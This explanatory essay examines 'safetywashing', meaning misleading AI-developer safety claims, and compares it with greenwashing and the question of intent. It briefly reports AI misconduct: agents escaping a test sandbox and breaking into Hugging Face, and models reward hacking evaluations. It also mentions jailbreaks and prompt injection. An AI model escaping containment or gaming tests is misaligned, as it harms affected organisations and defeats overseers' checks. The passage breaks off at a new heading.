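# Misleading safety claims by AI developers and the role of intent

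## What counts as a misleading safety claim by an AI developer?

A safety claim is a public statement by an AI developer about how safe a model is, how the developer tested it, or how the firm manages risk. It is misleading if it is likely to leave a reasonable audience with a false belief, even if it is literally true. Critics use "safetywashing" for the wider practice of presenting a product, project or firm as safer, or more committed to safety, than it is. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which means making a firm or product seem better for the environment than it is. People who use the term "safetywashing" disagree about whether it implies deliberate deception.

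### Where the claims appear and who relies on them

The most familiar safety claims appear in product marketing. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of its chatbot ChatGPT for teenagers and advertised it as "backed by protections". OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists specific features, such as default safeguards around self-harm and eating disorders, and also includes a commitment to "put teen safety first". The audience is teenagers and their parents, few of whom could test a safeguard.

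System cards, the reports developers publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, are for more technical readers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) as "low". The same summary also includes less favorable results. Anthropic tested the model as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer without the live product's extra safeguards, and it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. A headline is likely to include the reassuring verdict and leave out these results.

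Developers make some safety claims by reference to their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on when their strongest models count as dangerous and what the developers will then do. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, meaning that with the right tools Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI follows this admission of danger with a reassurance in the next sentence that it "significantly strengthened" its protections.

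Executives also make pledges. In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called on the leading companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to their models and training. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless", though Anthropic committed unilaterally to providing this access.

Finally, what executives say in interviews and in testimony to legislators can work as a safety claim, even when it is a warning. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, told a podcast that same month that the danger of AI was "very significant at this point". Ekonomim's *Yapay zekâ*, a Turkish newspaper column that uses the English word "safety-washing", argues that audiences see an executive who warns of danger as responsible, while investors conclude that the product must be very powerful. This is an interpretation, and the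 column gives no measurements to support it. Investors did have a lot of money at stake, since Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a rumoured valuation of up to 2 trillion dollars.

Employees rely on safety claims when they choose where to work. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) popularised the term in AI safety circles. One commenter on the post had left a well-paid job for AI policy work and come to doubt that the work helped. Scholl replied that people often mistakenly conclude that making AI more capable will somehow help with safety, just because an organisation's leaders voice token support for it.

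Legislators now rely on the claims too, including those in safety frameworks, which companies first wrote voluntarily. Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating them. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice that also requires a framework.

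### Why outsiders can rarely check

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an information asymmetry in which developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but leave much of this undisclosed. Developers have decent reasons for some of the secrecy. Details of training data, for instance, can be valuable to competitors, and withholding them can make a model more secure. Whatever the reason, outsiders still lack the information.

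Outsiders sometimes can't find out even how many people a developer employs on safety. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a columnist asked four leading developers for this number, and they declined to give it. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, then searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working on safety among more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimate was too low but declined to supply a better one. Anthropic's objection has some merit, because it says safety work is spread across its teams and a search for job titles would miss some of it, but outsiders can't tell how much.

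Released models are the main exception, since anyone with access can test them. The startup Gray Swan tested models for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in a test to score well without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such tests provide outside evidence about products, but they can't show what happened inside a company before release.

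Incident records are even harder to see. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. He alleges in his complaint, which no court has yet tested, that the company answered subpoenas with little beyond public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. If the state's account is right, even an official with subpoena power has trouble seeing the records.

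One outside evaluator now has some inside access at one AI developer. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, describes an arrangement from October 2026 under which six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, work with Anthropic's internal tools and publish their own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto publication, though it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand.

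Vague wording can make it hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise, even for an outsider with access to all its records. Stelling and her co-authors scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ran from 8% to 34%. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, but they also found that most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development.

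### False claims, misleading claims and claims about priorities

A claim can be false without misleading anyone much. In a change log for GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI (2026) recorded that it had revised the model's published results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because the earlier evaluations were misconfigured. Whether the incorrect figures misled readers depends on how large the error was and what readers had concluded from the figures.

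A true claim can also mislead. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it wrote in the system card that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet", a line thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The phrase is true as long as the earlier safeguards were weaker. A hurried reader may well take it to mean that the safeguards are strong enough, which the phrase doesn't support.

How a safety claim can be checked also depends on what it is about. "Parents can set Quiet Hours" describes a product, and a parent can check it in a minute. A claim that a safeguard reduces harm to teenagers is also about the product, and though it is harder to check, enough testing could in principle settle it. "Put teen safety first" concerns the firm's priorities, and so does Google DeepMind's statement to Mint that safety had always been a top priority. No test of the model bears directly on these claims,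 because a firm that puts safety first could still ship a dangerous product by mistake, and a firm that cares only about sales could ship a safe one. The relevant evidence is what the company did when safety would have taken extra time or money, and outsiders don't see the budgets, staffing and meetings that would show this.

The lawsuits of late 2026 contain both sorts of complaint. Eight states sued OpenAI in October. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as a safe product even though its design put children at serious risk. This complaint is mainly about a product. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press,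 2026). California's attorney general went further and blamed a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". OpenAI answered that it takes misalignment seriously and that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

### What the speaker may have had in mind

Suppose a developer announces that it runs its dangerous experiments in a sealed environment, and the environment has a hole in it. The public ends up with the same false belief whatever the developer was thinking. The speaker's state of mind could still be any of four things:

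- Intent to deceive: the speaker knows about the hole and makes the announcement so that people will believe there isn't one. More generally, this is making a statement in order to cause a belief that the speaker thinks false.
- Recklessness: the speaker has seen warning signs, knows there is a serious chance that the announcement misleads, and makes it anyway.
- Negligence: the speaker has no such suspicion, but only because nobody made the checks that a reasonable speaker in that position would have made.
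- Honest and careful error: the developer made those checks, they found nothing, and the hole was there all the same.

If a developer announces a safety claim, learns a month later that it is wrong, and leaves the announcement on its website, it is no longer making an honest mistake.

Real cases are hard to place on this scale from outside. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, California alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had got out. Ignoring a sign one has understood is at least reckless, while missing a sign that a careful firm would have caught is negligent. OpenAI describes its work since the incident as "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did, but that leaves open what anyone at the company knew when it gave the assurances.

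### Where "safetywashing" came from

Adam Scholl proposed the word on 1 July 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. His first example was a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. By his account, Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, though he warned in a footnote that his source was hostile to Chevron and might itself be misleading. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Scholl expected that as the field attracted more money and attention, more people would have an incentive to "misleadingly portray themselves or their projects as more alignment-friendly than they are". He gave the example of a company that wanted to train models to operate every piece of software in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".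 He guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted that he knew only what was on the company's website.

Scholl thought the central cases of greenwashing involve deception, but he did not make deceit a condition. He was sure that some hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels come from people who "earnestly care", though he added that hotels might care less about wasted water if it cost them less. So the possibility that incentives could produce greenwashing without anyone lying was there from the beginning.

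Scholl may not have been the first to use the word "safety-washing". A commenter, jacquesthibs, remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018. Scholl had searched before posting and found little, which jacquesthibs attributed to most of those conversations taking place on Twitter and maybe Slack. That is plausible, but the evidence for the earlier use is still one person's memory.

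A few months after Scholl's post, in 2023, a similar one appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in doing good effectively. Its author had drafted it before noticing Scholl's. Its definition covers misleading people into thinking either that a product or practice is safe or that safety is a big priority for a company. This matches the division between claims about products and claims about firms. The definition again leaves open whether the company must intend to mislead.

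In 2024, Ren and colleagues gave "safetywashing" a narrower meaning in research, using it to describe passing off gains in a model's general ability as gains in safety. Later literature hasn't kept strictly to this meaning. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites their work but applies the word to any organisation that creates an appearance of robust safety through disclosures or formal metrics that do little for safety.

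"AI washing" is different from making misleading safety claims. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) defines it as exaggerating or falsely advertising the use of AI in a product, service or strategy, as when a firm relabels a simple rule-following program "AI-powered". Newspapers have stretched the term further, and The Week's *Companies are increasingly AI washing* applies it to employers who blame AI for layoffs that had other causes. AI washing in the original sense overstates how much AI is used, whereas the doubt about frontier developers' claims is how safe their AI is. The two can overlap, for example when a company advertises a service as fully autonomous and 99% accurate although people are quietly doing part of the work, since customers may then trust it with tasks it can't safely do alone.

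None of these definitions settles what makes a safety claim misleading, given that a true statement can mislead and a false one may do little damage, or whether someone must have intended the claim to mislead. The argument about safety claims depends on both questions.

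## What does the comparison with greenwashing explain, and where does it break down?

The word "safetywashing" is modeled on "greenwashing", and people who use it usually have the environmental cases in mind. Researchers have studied greenwashing for more than three decades and still disagree about whether it has to be deliberate. If the comparison with AI safety is a good one, some of their findings should apply to safetywashing too.

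### From hotel towels to oil advertisements

Jay Westerveld, an environmentalist who was then a student, coined "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay. According to *What Is Greenwashing?*, a guide by the American environmental group NRDC, he had visited a hotel in Fiji that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake, which also saved the hotel money. Washing fewer towels does save water, but Westerveld objected to the hotel's motive. *Defining Greenwashing* (Spaniol, Danilova-Jensen and colleagues, 2024) quotes him as calling greenwashing a "method of increasing profits" rather than a genuine attempt to help the environment. When Scholl proposed the term "safetywashing", he thought that some of the people who had put up signs with requests like the hotel's were sincere.

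Chevron, which owns the butterfly preserve in Scholl's post, started its "People Do" advertisements a year before Westerveld's essay. One showed a turtle swimming around a disused oil platform, which the company presented as a nature sanctuary. *After greenwashing* (Bowen, 2014) reports that Chevron's environmental reputation improved relative to other oil companies among consumers in the areas where the advertisements ran, and that the campaign won a marketing award in 1990. A later Chevron campaign, "We Agree", went less well. In 2010, an actor and a street artist who had been approached to work on it leaked the plans to environmental activists. A few hours before the official launch, a pair of pranksters called The Yes Men released a nearly identical spoof in which Chevron agreed that "oil companies should clean up their messes".

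"Greenwash" entered the Oxford English Dictionary in 1999. The dictionary derives it from "whitewash", a deliberate attempt to conceal unpleasant facts. Bowen thinks the early American use was closer to "brainwashing", which is also deliberate. Bowen's reason is that the first American writers on the subject worried about powerful companies shaping what people believed about the environment.

### Why researchers assumed it was deliberate

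When Bowen reviewed the academic definitions of greenwashing, she found four assumptions in most of them:

- Greenwashing is a decision about what information to disclose.
- It is deliberate.
- Companies start it.
- It benefits the company and harms society.

She listed these assumptions to criticise them. A company can create a green impression with a new headquarters as well as with a report. Governments and environmental groups also spread false reassurance. Even an empty green label may do some good in the long run if it gets people talking and leads to real commitments. For safety claims, the most important assumption is that greenwashing is deliberate.

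Bowen found this assumption in phrases such as "a strategy that companies adopt" and "active dissemination", which imply that someone in the firm decides to greenwash. She could see why it appeals to activists, who need someone to blame, and to researchers on corporate decision-making, who need a decision to study. But a firm's actions can also fail to match its words without anyone deciding this. Different departments may each do something reasonable that doesn't add up to what the company promised, a project may fail, or managers may fool themselves about how well it is going.

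Her example is HSBC, which committed in 2005 to being carbon neutral and gave up in 2011, explaining that the market for carbon offsets hadn't developed as it had expected. If the explanation is right, the bank made a promise it turned out to be unable to keep, and nobody lied. But the explanation is HSBC's own, and a bank that had lost interest might have said the same thing.

Bowen kept the word "greenwashing" for deliberate cases and introduced a wider term, "symbolic corporate environmentalism", for all the meanings people attach to a company's green activities, whether or not those activities help the environment. So she objected less to the usual definition of greenwashing than to the habit of applying the word to every gap between words and actions.

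### How Seele and Schultz extended the comparison to AI

In 2022 the business ethics researchers Peter Seele and Mario Schultz used the greenwashing literature to build a model of "machinewashing", their field's term for misleading words or actions by organisations about the ethics of their AI systems. They divided greenwashing into antecedents, goals, practices, manifestations and outcomes, and looked for the AI counterpart of each.

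Seele and Schultz named uncertain regulation as the most important of the pressures that make misleading claims likely, for both greenwashing and machinewashing. When there are few binding rules, a company can publish ethical principles for its AI and ignore them without legal trouble. Meanwhile, campaigners, journalists, competitors, customers and investors give it reasons to look good.

The goals are much the same too. Companies want a better reputation, an advantage over competitors, and enough public acceptance to keep operating. Seele and Schultz added that technology companies want to keep control of their data, their algorithms, and the debate about AI ethics.

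One classification divides misleading practices into those that use words, images, omission, symbolic actions and lobbying. All of these exist in greenwashing, but AI adds a few possibilities. A system can itself mislead people, for instance by imitating a human. A company can use intellectual property rights to keep outsiders from examining an algorithm, or quietly change a system's purpose with a software update.

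Their examples were vague principles about "trustworthy" AI, IBM's slogan that its Watson system was helping doctors "outthink cancer", the celebrity robot Sophia, and corporate ethics boards that achieve little. These examples are quite different. The IBM slogan is a medical claim that someone could check, while an ethics board misleads only people who think it has powers it lacks.

Machinewashing can improve a company's reputation, make customers and staff more loyal, and delay or weaken legislation. Seele and Schultz thought that it goes further than greenwashing in its use of lobbying. It can also backfire, as when Google dropped an AI ethics council after its employees protested.

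The model helps show where to look, but it is conceptual, and Seele and Schultz called for empirical work to test it. They defined machinewashing as "a strategy that organizations adopt to engage in misleading behavior" about ethical AI, which makes it deliberate by definition. The wording closely follows one of the greenwashing definitions that Bowen had criticised. They also cited Bowen for four core assumptions of greenwashing research and added a fifth about its subject matter. They said that researchers should challenge inherited assumptions, and they challenged several, but they kept the assumption of deliberateness when they applied these ideas to AI.

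The model of greenwashing used in the comparison doesn't require an intent to mislead. It includes among the causes the "bounded rationality" of managers, who decide with limited time and information. Its proponents also noted that AI systems often do things their designers never planned. Either could lead a company to mislead people without a strategy to do so.

Later work also assumes that companies mislead on purpose. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* builds on greenwashing too, and calls AI washing a form of "strategic deception". It deals mostly with exaggerated claims about capability, but one of its examples is a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. A company could do that cynically, but it could also publish the pledge in good faith and never put those measures in place.

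### How many definitions require intent?

Koch and Denner (2025) collected 646 definitions of greenwashing from 332 journal articles and found that only 11.1% explicitly mention intention. They appear to contradict Bowen because they mainly recorded explicit terms such as "deliberate" and "intentional", whereas Bowen also counted words like "strategy" and "selective", which suggest a decision without stating that there was one. Koch and Denner also found that 72.4% of the definitions mention some form of deceptiveness, a category that includes both "misleading" and "deceiving". So 11.1% probably underestimates the share of researchers who assume an intent to deceive, but it is hard to call intent an agreed part of the definition.

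Koch and Denner define greenwashing, without reference to intent, as a discrepancy between what an organisation communicates and what it does, in which the organisation portrays itself, its products or its processes as greener than they are. The discrepancy arises because the information is false, vague, irrelevant or selective.

Spaniol and colleagues analyzed 79 definitions and came to the opposite conclusion. Under their definition, a private firm is greenwashing only if it makes an environmental claim to market a product or service, cannot substantiate the claim, intends to deceive, and seeks a competitive advantage. They are this strict because if critics accuse every company of greenwashing, consumers may stop believing any green claim or stop caring about the accusations, and companies that do mislead people will feel less pressure.

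Their case for intent is weaker. They assume that companies are rational and so know whether they can support their claims, which would make an unsupported claim either intentional or at least correctable. But a company can also correct an honest mistake, so the fact that a claim is correctable doesn't show intent. Their word counts don't settle the matter either, since "misleading" occurs 19 times in the definitions they collected and forms of "deliberate" only nine times. They also admit that deceptive intent is often hard to establish, because companies often promise too much and then fall short.

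Their definition would leave out many AI safety claims for an unrelated reason: it covers only the marketing of products and services to consumers. If a developer deliberately misled a legislative committee about its models, the definition wouldn't apply.

### Judging by the audience or by an accusation

Lyon and Montgomery (2015), in *The Means and End of Greenwash*, define greenwash as communication that misleads people into overly positive beliefs about an organisation's environmental performance, practices or products. They state that "greenwashing need not be deliberate". People interpret what they hear based on what they already believe, and they may infer too much even from a carefully limited statement. Because the definition depends on what the audience comes to believe, it also covers pictures. Shell once had to withdraw an image of flowers growing out of a smokestack, although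 it made no false statement in words.

Research on advertising offers a way to apply this definition. Experimenters show an advertisement to some people and not to others, and count it as misleading if the people who saw it hold more false beliefs. They don't need to know what the advertiser was thinking. The result depends on whom they recruit, because an advertisement that fools trusting people may not fool sceptics. The experimenters also have to know which beliefs are false, which is much harder for a frontier model than for a paper plate.

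Before he wrote about machinewashing, Peter Seele had argued against treating greenwashing mainly as a deliberate strategy. In *Greenwashing Revisited*, Seele and Gatti (2017) say that existing definitions overemphasise the strategic intention to mislead and leave out unjust allegations. They treat greenwashing as something that a company and its accusers create together, when the company sends a misleading green message and someone outside accuses it of doing so. A misleading message that nobody objects to is only "potential greenwashing", and an accusation against a company whose message was accurate is "false greenwashing".

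A name for false accusations is useful, since critics of AI developers can also be wrong. But if safetywashing required an accusation, a developer that kept all its unfavourable test results secret could avoid safetywashing simply by not getting caught. Very few researchers have followed Seele and Gatti in requiring one, and only 1.7% of the definitions in Koch and Denner's collection mention an accusation.

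### How regulators define it

The European Union's three financial supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities, agreed on a common understanding of greenwashing in June 2023. ESMA's *ESAs put forward common understanding of greenwashing and warn on risks* (2023) describes it as a practice in which statements, actions or communications "do not clearly and fairly reflect the underlying sustainability profile" of a company or financial product. Lexgo, a legal news site, lists "intentional or unintentional" among the features of greenwashing that the authorities set out. Investment Officer's *EU in no rush to address confusion over greenwashing* reports that they told journalists at a briefing that unintentional greenwashing was basically just as bad, because what matters in the end is protecting consumers and investors. They repeated their definition in their final reports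 in 2024, according to EBA's *ESAs call for enhanced supervision and improved market practice on sustainability-related claims*. The definition guides the supervision of financial firms and is not a general law on green claims.

The US Federal Trade Commission's Green Guides advise companies on how to avoid misleading environmental claims. Lyon and Montgomery note that the Guides, revised in 2012, don't have the force of law, but that the agency has filed complaints over claims that would mislead a "reasonable consumer". In 2010, for instance, it warned companies against calling paper plates biodegradable when most end up in landfills. A manufacturer could have sincerely believed that its plates were biodegradable, and they might have broken down in a compost heap.

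EU Directive 2024/825 takes a more specific approach and bans particular kinds of environmental claims. Member states were due to apply it from September 2026. In Spaniol and colleagues' summary of the rules, a company may not:

- display a sustainability label unless a certification scheme or a public authority stands behind it;
- make a generic environmental claim if it can't show recognised excellent performance;
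- make a claim about a whole product that is true of only one aspect of it;
- present something the law requires of every such product as a special feature of its own.

A regulator can apply all of these rules without finding out why the company made the claim. The directive covers environmental claims and not AI safety, but a large AI developer could do something much like the boasting about legal requirements that it bans. California requires large developers to have a safety framework, so a developer would be doing this if it advertised its framework as a sign of unusual care.

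Companies can win even when the law doesn't require proof of intent. Danish marketing law prohibits practices that are likely to deceive the average consumer, and a Danish court found that the slogan "Danish pork is more climate-friendly than you think" was not misleading.

### What carries over to AI safety

Shoppers can't tell how green a window cleaner is by looking at the bottle, so they have to rely on what the company says. SC Johnson printed a "Greenlist" logo on its Windex cleaner, and a customer sued because he had taken it to mean that an independent body had certified the product. The company, which Lyon and Montgomery describe as having a long history of environmental initiatives, settled. A parent whose teenager uses a chatbot has the same problem judging its safety, and so does a legislator reading a system card. If anything, the problem is worse with AI, because even experts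 can't fully explain how some systems work, as Seele and Schultz point out.

A company can also benefit from looking virtuous, whether or not it is. Chevron's reputation improved where its advertisements ran, even though it was still an oil company. A reputation for safety may likewise help an AI developer with customers, recruits and governments, although how strongly these benefits affect what developers say is a separate question.

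Rules for green claims were weak for a long time. Spaniol and colleagues quote an earlier description of them as "lax and uncertain", which also fairly described the rules for AI when Seele and Schultz were writing. That description fits less well now that California can fine developers for violating their own frameworks, though the fines are small for companies of their size.

### Where the comparison breaks down

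#### Safety has no agreed unit

Bowen expected crude greenwashing to decline, partly because outsiders were getting better at measuring pollution. She described AirCasting, a phone app that let users record and map air quality with a small monitor. It isn't clear that the decline happened. Koch and Denner cite research from 2024 that found that more than 70% of leading global companies' sustainability claims on social media were misleading.

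Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds' 600% stock surge says a lot*, argues that greenwashing became harder once companies had to report on the same metrics, outside firms verified the figures and regulators imposed penalties. US regulators could establish that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests because exhaust can be measured. The company paid over $30 billion in fines, settlements and criminal charges.

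AI safety has no standard unit of measurement like the tonne of carbon dioxide. Dhanorkar writes mainly about companies that oversell AI, but his complaint about audits also applies to safety claims. One auditor may test a system extensively while another accepts what the company's documents say, and nobody can compare the results.

Environmental claims can also be hard to assess. Lyon and Montgomery give the example of biofuels, which companies adopt to reduce global warming although it is unclear whether they help. People argue about what environmental measurements mean, while in AI safety they haven't agreed on what to measure.

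#### The worst harms may be rare or in the future

Seele and Schultz observed that an oil spill attracts far more attention than a leak of private data. Harm is even harder to see in the case of the catastrophic risks that frontier developers discuss, because it may never have occurred when the developer makes its claim.

Suppose a developer says that its models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, when the true chance is 1 in 50. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% if the developer were right, and still about 82% at the true figure. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore do very little to show that the developer had understated the risk twentyfold.

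Much of the damage from climate change, like that from AI catastrophes, lies in the future, but scientists can already measure the emissions that will cause it. Researchers have no agreed early measure of this kind for AI catastrophes. The comparison with greenwashing works better for AI harms that occur in the present. If a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice, perhaps thousands of times, researchers can count the cases, much as they can measure pollution.

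#### Models change after the claim

A bottle of window cleaner stays more or less the same after the company prints the label, but developers update AI models after release, and customers connect them to new tools and use them for new tasks. Seele and Schultz called algorithms "fluid" for this reason. A developer's claim about a model can be accurate at release and misleading six months later, even if the company has said nothing new. It is hard to call this a strategy unless someone at the company noticed that the claim had become misleading and chose not to correct it.

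#### Developers warn about their own products

A familiar definition of greenwashing, which Lyon and Montgomery quote, is disclosing the good news about a company's performance without fully disclosing the bad. A developer that volunteers bad news doesn't fit this definition. Chevron advertised with turtles and sunrises, whereas AI executives tell legislators and podcast audiences that AI is dangerous, and OpenAI itself announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

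Researchers call it "greenhushing" when companies present themselves as less green than they are. That term doesn't fit developers that exaggerate the danger of their models either, because a company that hides its good deeds gets no credit for them, while a developer can gain from exaggerating. The same warning may make its product seem more dangerous than it is and the firm seem more careful than it is. A developer's warning may also be accurate, in which case it is the kind of disclosure that critics of greenwashing have asked for.

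### Have the missing watchdogs arrived?

Seele and Schultz wrote that, with a few exceptions such as AlgorithmWatch, AI lacked the campaign groups and government bodies that police green claims. They also thought outsiders would find it very difficult or even impossible to assess an AI system without the company's cooperation.

Their claim that watchdogs are missing is now out of date. Gray Swan publishes test results for released models, and Stelling and colleagues have scored twelve developers' safety frameworks. State attorneys general have sued OpenAI over its safety claims. The Federal Trade Commission started a campaign against deceptive AI claims in 2024, although Dhanorkar says the Trump administration has partly scaled it back.

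The point about cooperation has held up better. METR's staff can work with Anthropic's internal tools because Anthropic invited them. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and, by his account, still got little beyond public material. Dhanorkar notes that corporate sustainability took more than 25 years to get from its first frameworks to mandatory standards, and he doubts there will be that much time for AI.

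### Which definition of safetywashing does the comparison support?

The features that AI safety shares with environmental performance explain how a false impression can arise and last, but they don't show what anyone at the company was thinking. If customers can't check a quality but reward companies for appearing to have it, and regulators rarely step in, then companies that lie will do well, and so will companies that believe their own publicity. The comparison therefore supports defining safetywashing by the false impression of safety it creates, whatever the motive. Koch and Denner and the European supervisors define greenwashing similarly.

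Seele and Schultz took the idea that safetywashing must be a deliberate strategy from the greenwashing literature, where Bowen had already criticised it, and their examples from AI companies don't independently establish it. Some developers may well mislead people on purpose, and a critic who thinks so can say "deliberate" and give the evidence. A wider definition that doesn't require intent has a disadvantage, because any word ending in "-washing" sounds like an accusation of dishonesty. Critics who use "safetywashing" for an honest mistake should probably make clear that they aren't alleging dishonesty.

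The definition also needs adjusting because AI safety is so hard to measure. To show that a company presented a product as greener than it is, a critic has to know how green it is. But nobody, including the developer, knows exactly how likely a frontier model is to cause a catastrophe. A critic can sometimes show instead that a developer claimed more than its evidence supported. Although Spaniol and colleagues insist on intent, their definition helps here because they also require that the company be unable to substantiate its claim. A developer that tested a model for an afternoon and then announced that the risk of catastrophe was negligible would be safetywashing in this sense, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

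## How can a safety statement mislead even when its words are true?

A developer can imply more than its evidence supports without writing a false sentence, because readers infer more than the text states. They take "tested" to mean "passed" and "safe" to mean safe from whatever worries them most. Developers can encourage these mistakes on purpose, but most can also happen unintentionally.

### Vague assurances

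*A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, 2025), Google's November 2025 launch announcement, calls Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet" and says it went through a more comprehensive set of safety tests than any earlier Google model. The first claim, like OpenAI's "strongest safeguards yet", only compares the model with its predecessors. The second is about how much testing Google did, and would be true even if the model had done badly on most of the tests.

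Google did give some specifics. It named several outside testers and wrote that the model was better at resisting prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the text that a model reads. It also referred readers to the model card, a short technical report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, as one of the main risks. The company describes this as "improved compared to Gemini 2.5 Pro but still an open research problem". That is much more informative than "our most secure model yet", because it makes the same favourable comparison but also acknowledges that the problem remains.

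A vague assurance can mislead even if nobody intends it to. Someone in marketing may have to summarise a long report in one line and sincerely believe that line. If each model is slightly more secure than the last, a company can truthfully write "most secure yet" at every launch without ever asking whether any model is secure enough.

### When "safe" changes its meaning

Some people call a model safe if it can't help anyone cause a catastrophe. Others mean that it won't insult customers or make things up. OpenAI started a public web page of test results in May 2025, which Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* covered as a transparency measure. In OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), the company wrote that it runs evaluations "to measure each model's safety and performance". It listed four kinds of test:

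- whether the model refuses requests for things like hateful content or illicit advice;
- whether jailbreaks can get harmful content out of it;
- how often it makes factual errors;
- whether it follows the right instructions when instructions conflict.

These are sensible things to test, and a false answer to a medical question can hurt someone. But none of the tests measures how much damage a model could do if its refusals failed. A reader who sees high scores on a page about safety could easily conclude that the risk of catastrophe is low.

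Google DeepMind avoids some of this confusion in the Gemini 3 card by using separate headings for "Ethics and Content Safety" and "Frontier Safety". The first covers content such as hate speech, harassment and sexual material, and the second covers dangers such as the model's ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks. A model can do well on one and still raise concern on the other. Google DeepMind reported a fall of 10.4 percentage points in what appears to be the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro's text answers broke its content policies. In the same document, it reported that the model had reached the company's alert threshold for cyberattack skills.

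This ambiguity can arise without any intent to mislead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. They found that AI ethics has mostly studied injustice and tangible harms, while AI safety has tried to anticipate risks from more capable systems. A language model classified 95.4% of the papers as not substantively engaging with the other field. People from these two fields could both sincerely call a model safe and mean different things. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that people may use the other community's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own priorities.

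### Leaving things out

Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without any safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. This left the public uninformed, but people could see that the report was missing. A partial report can be more misleading because it looks complete.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model did so well on one biology test that the company wrote that it no longer considered the test "a valid rule-out evaluation", meaning one that could show that a model wasn't dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude 4, it reported that the new models scored below the test's threshold but didn't repeat the warning. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, pointed this out in a 2025 review of the companies' test reports. Someone who read only the later report would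 probably have found the result more reassuring than Anthropic had reason to.

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives only the change in content-safety scores, not the starting point, so a fall of 10.4 points could be from 12% to about 2%, or from 60% to about 50%. The company also writes that Gemini 3 Pro "outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro across both safety and tone", although the score for answers about images apparently got 3.1 points worse. Staff reviewed the losses by hand and found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or "not egregious". That may well be right, but readers would need to see some of the examples to judge.

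Developers also leave out details about the people who did the testing. *Audit Cards* (2025) finds that most existing evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and type and level of access. A developer can truthfully say "outside experts tested the model" whether those experts had full access for two months or spent an afternoon typing into the chatbot.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and recommends more transparency where developers still disclose little. Some of these omissions are sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon might help someone make one. Others probably happen because several people each cut what seemed unimportant. A company that leaves out a result because it looks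 bad is doing something worse, but the published report may look the same.

### A weak test for a strong conclusion

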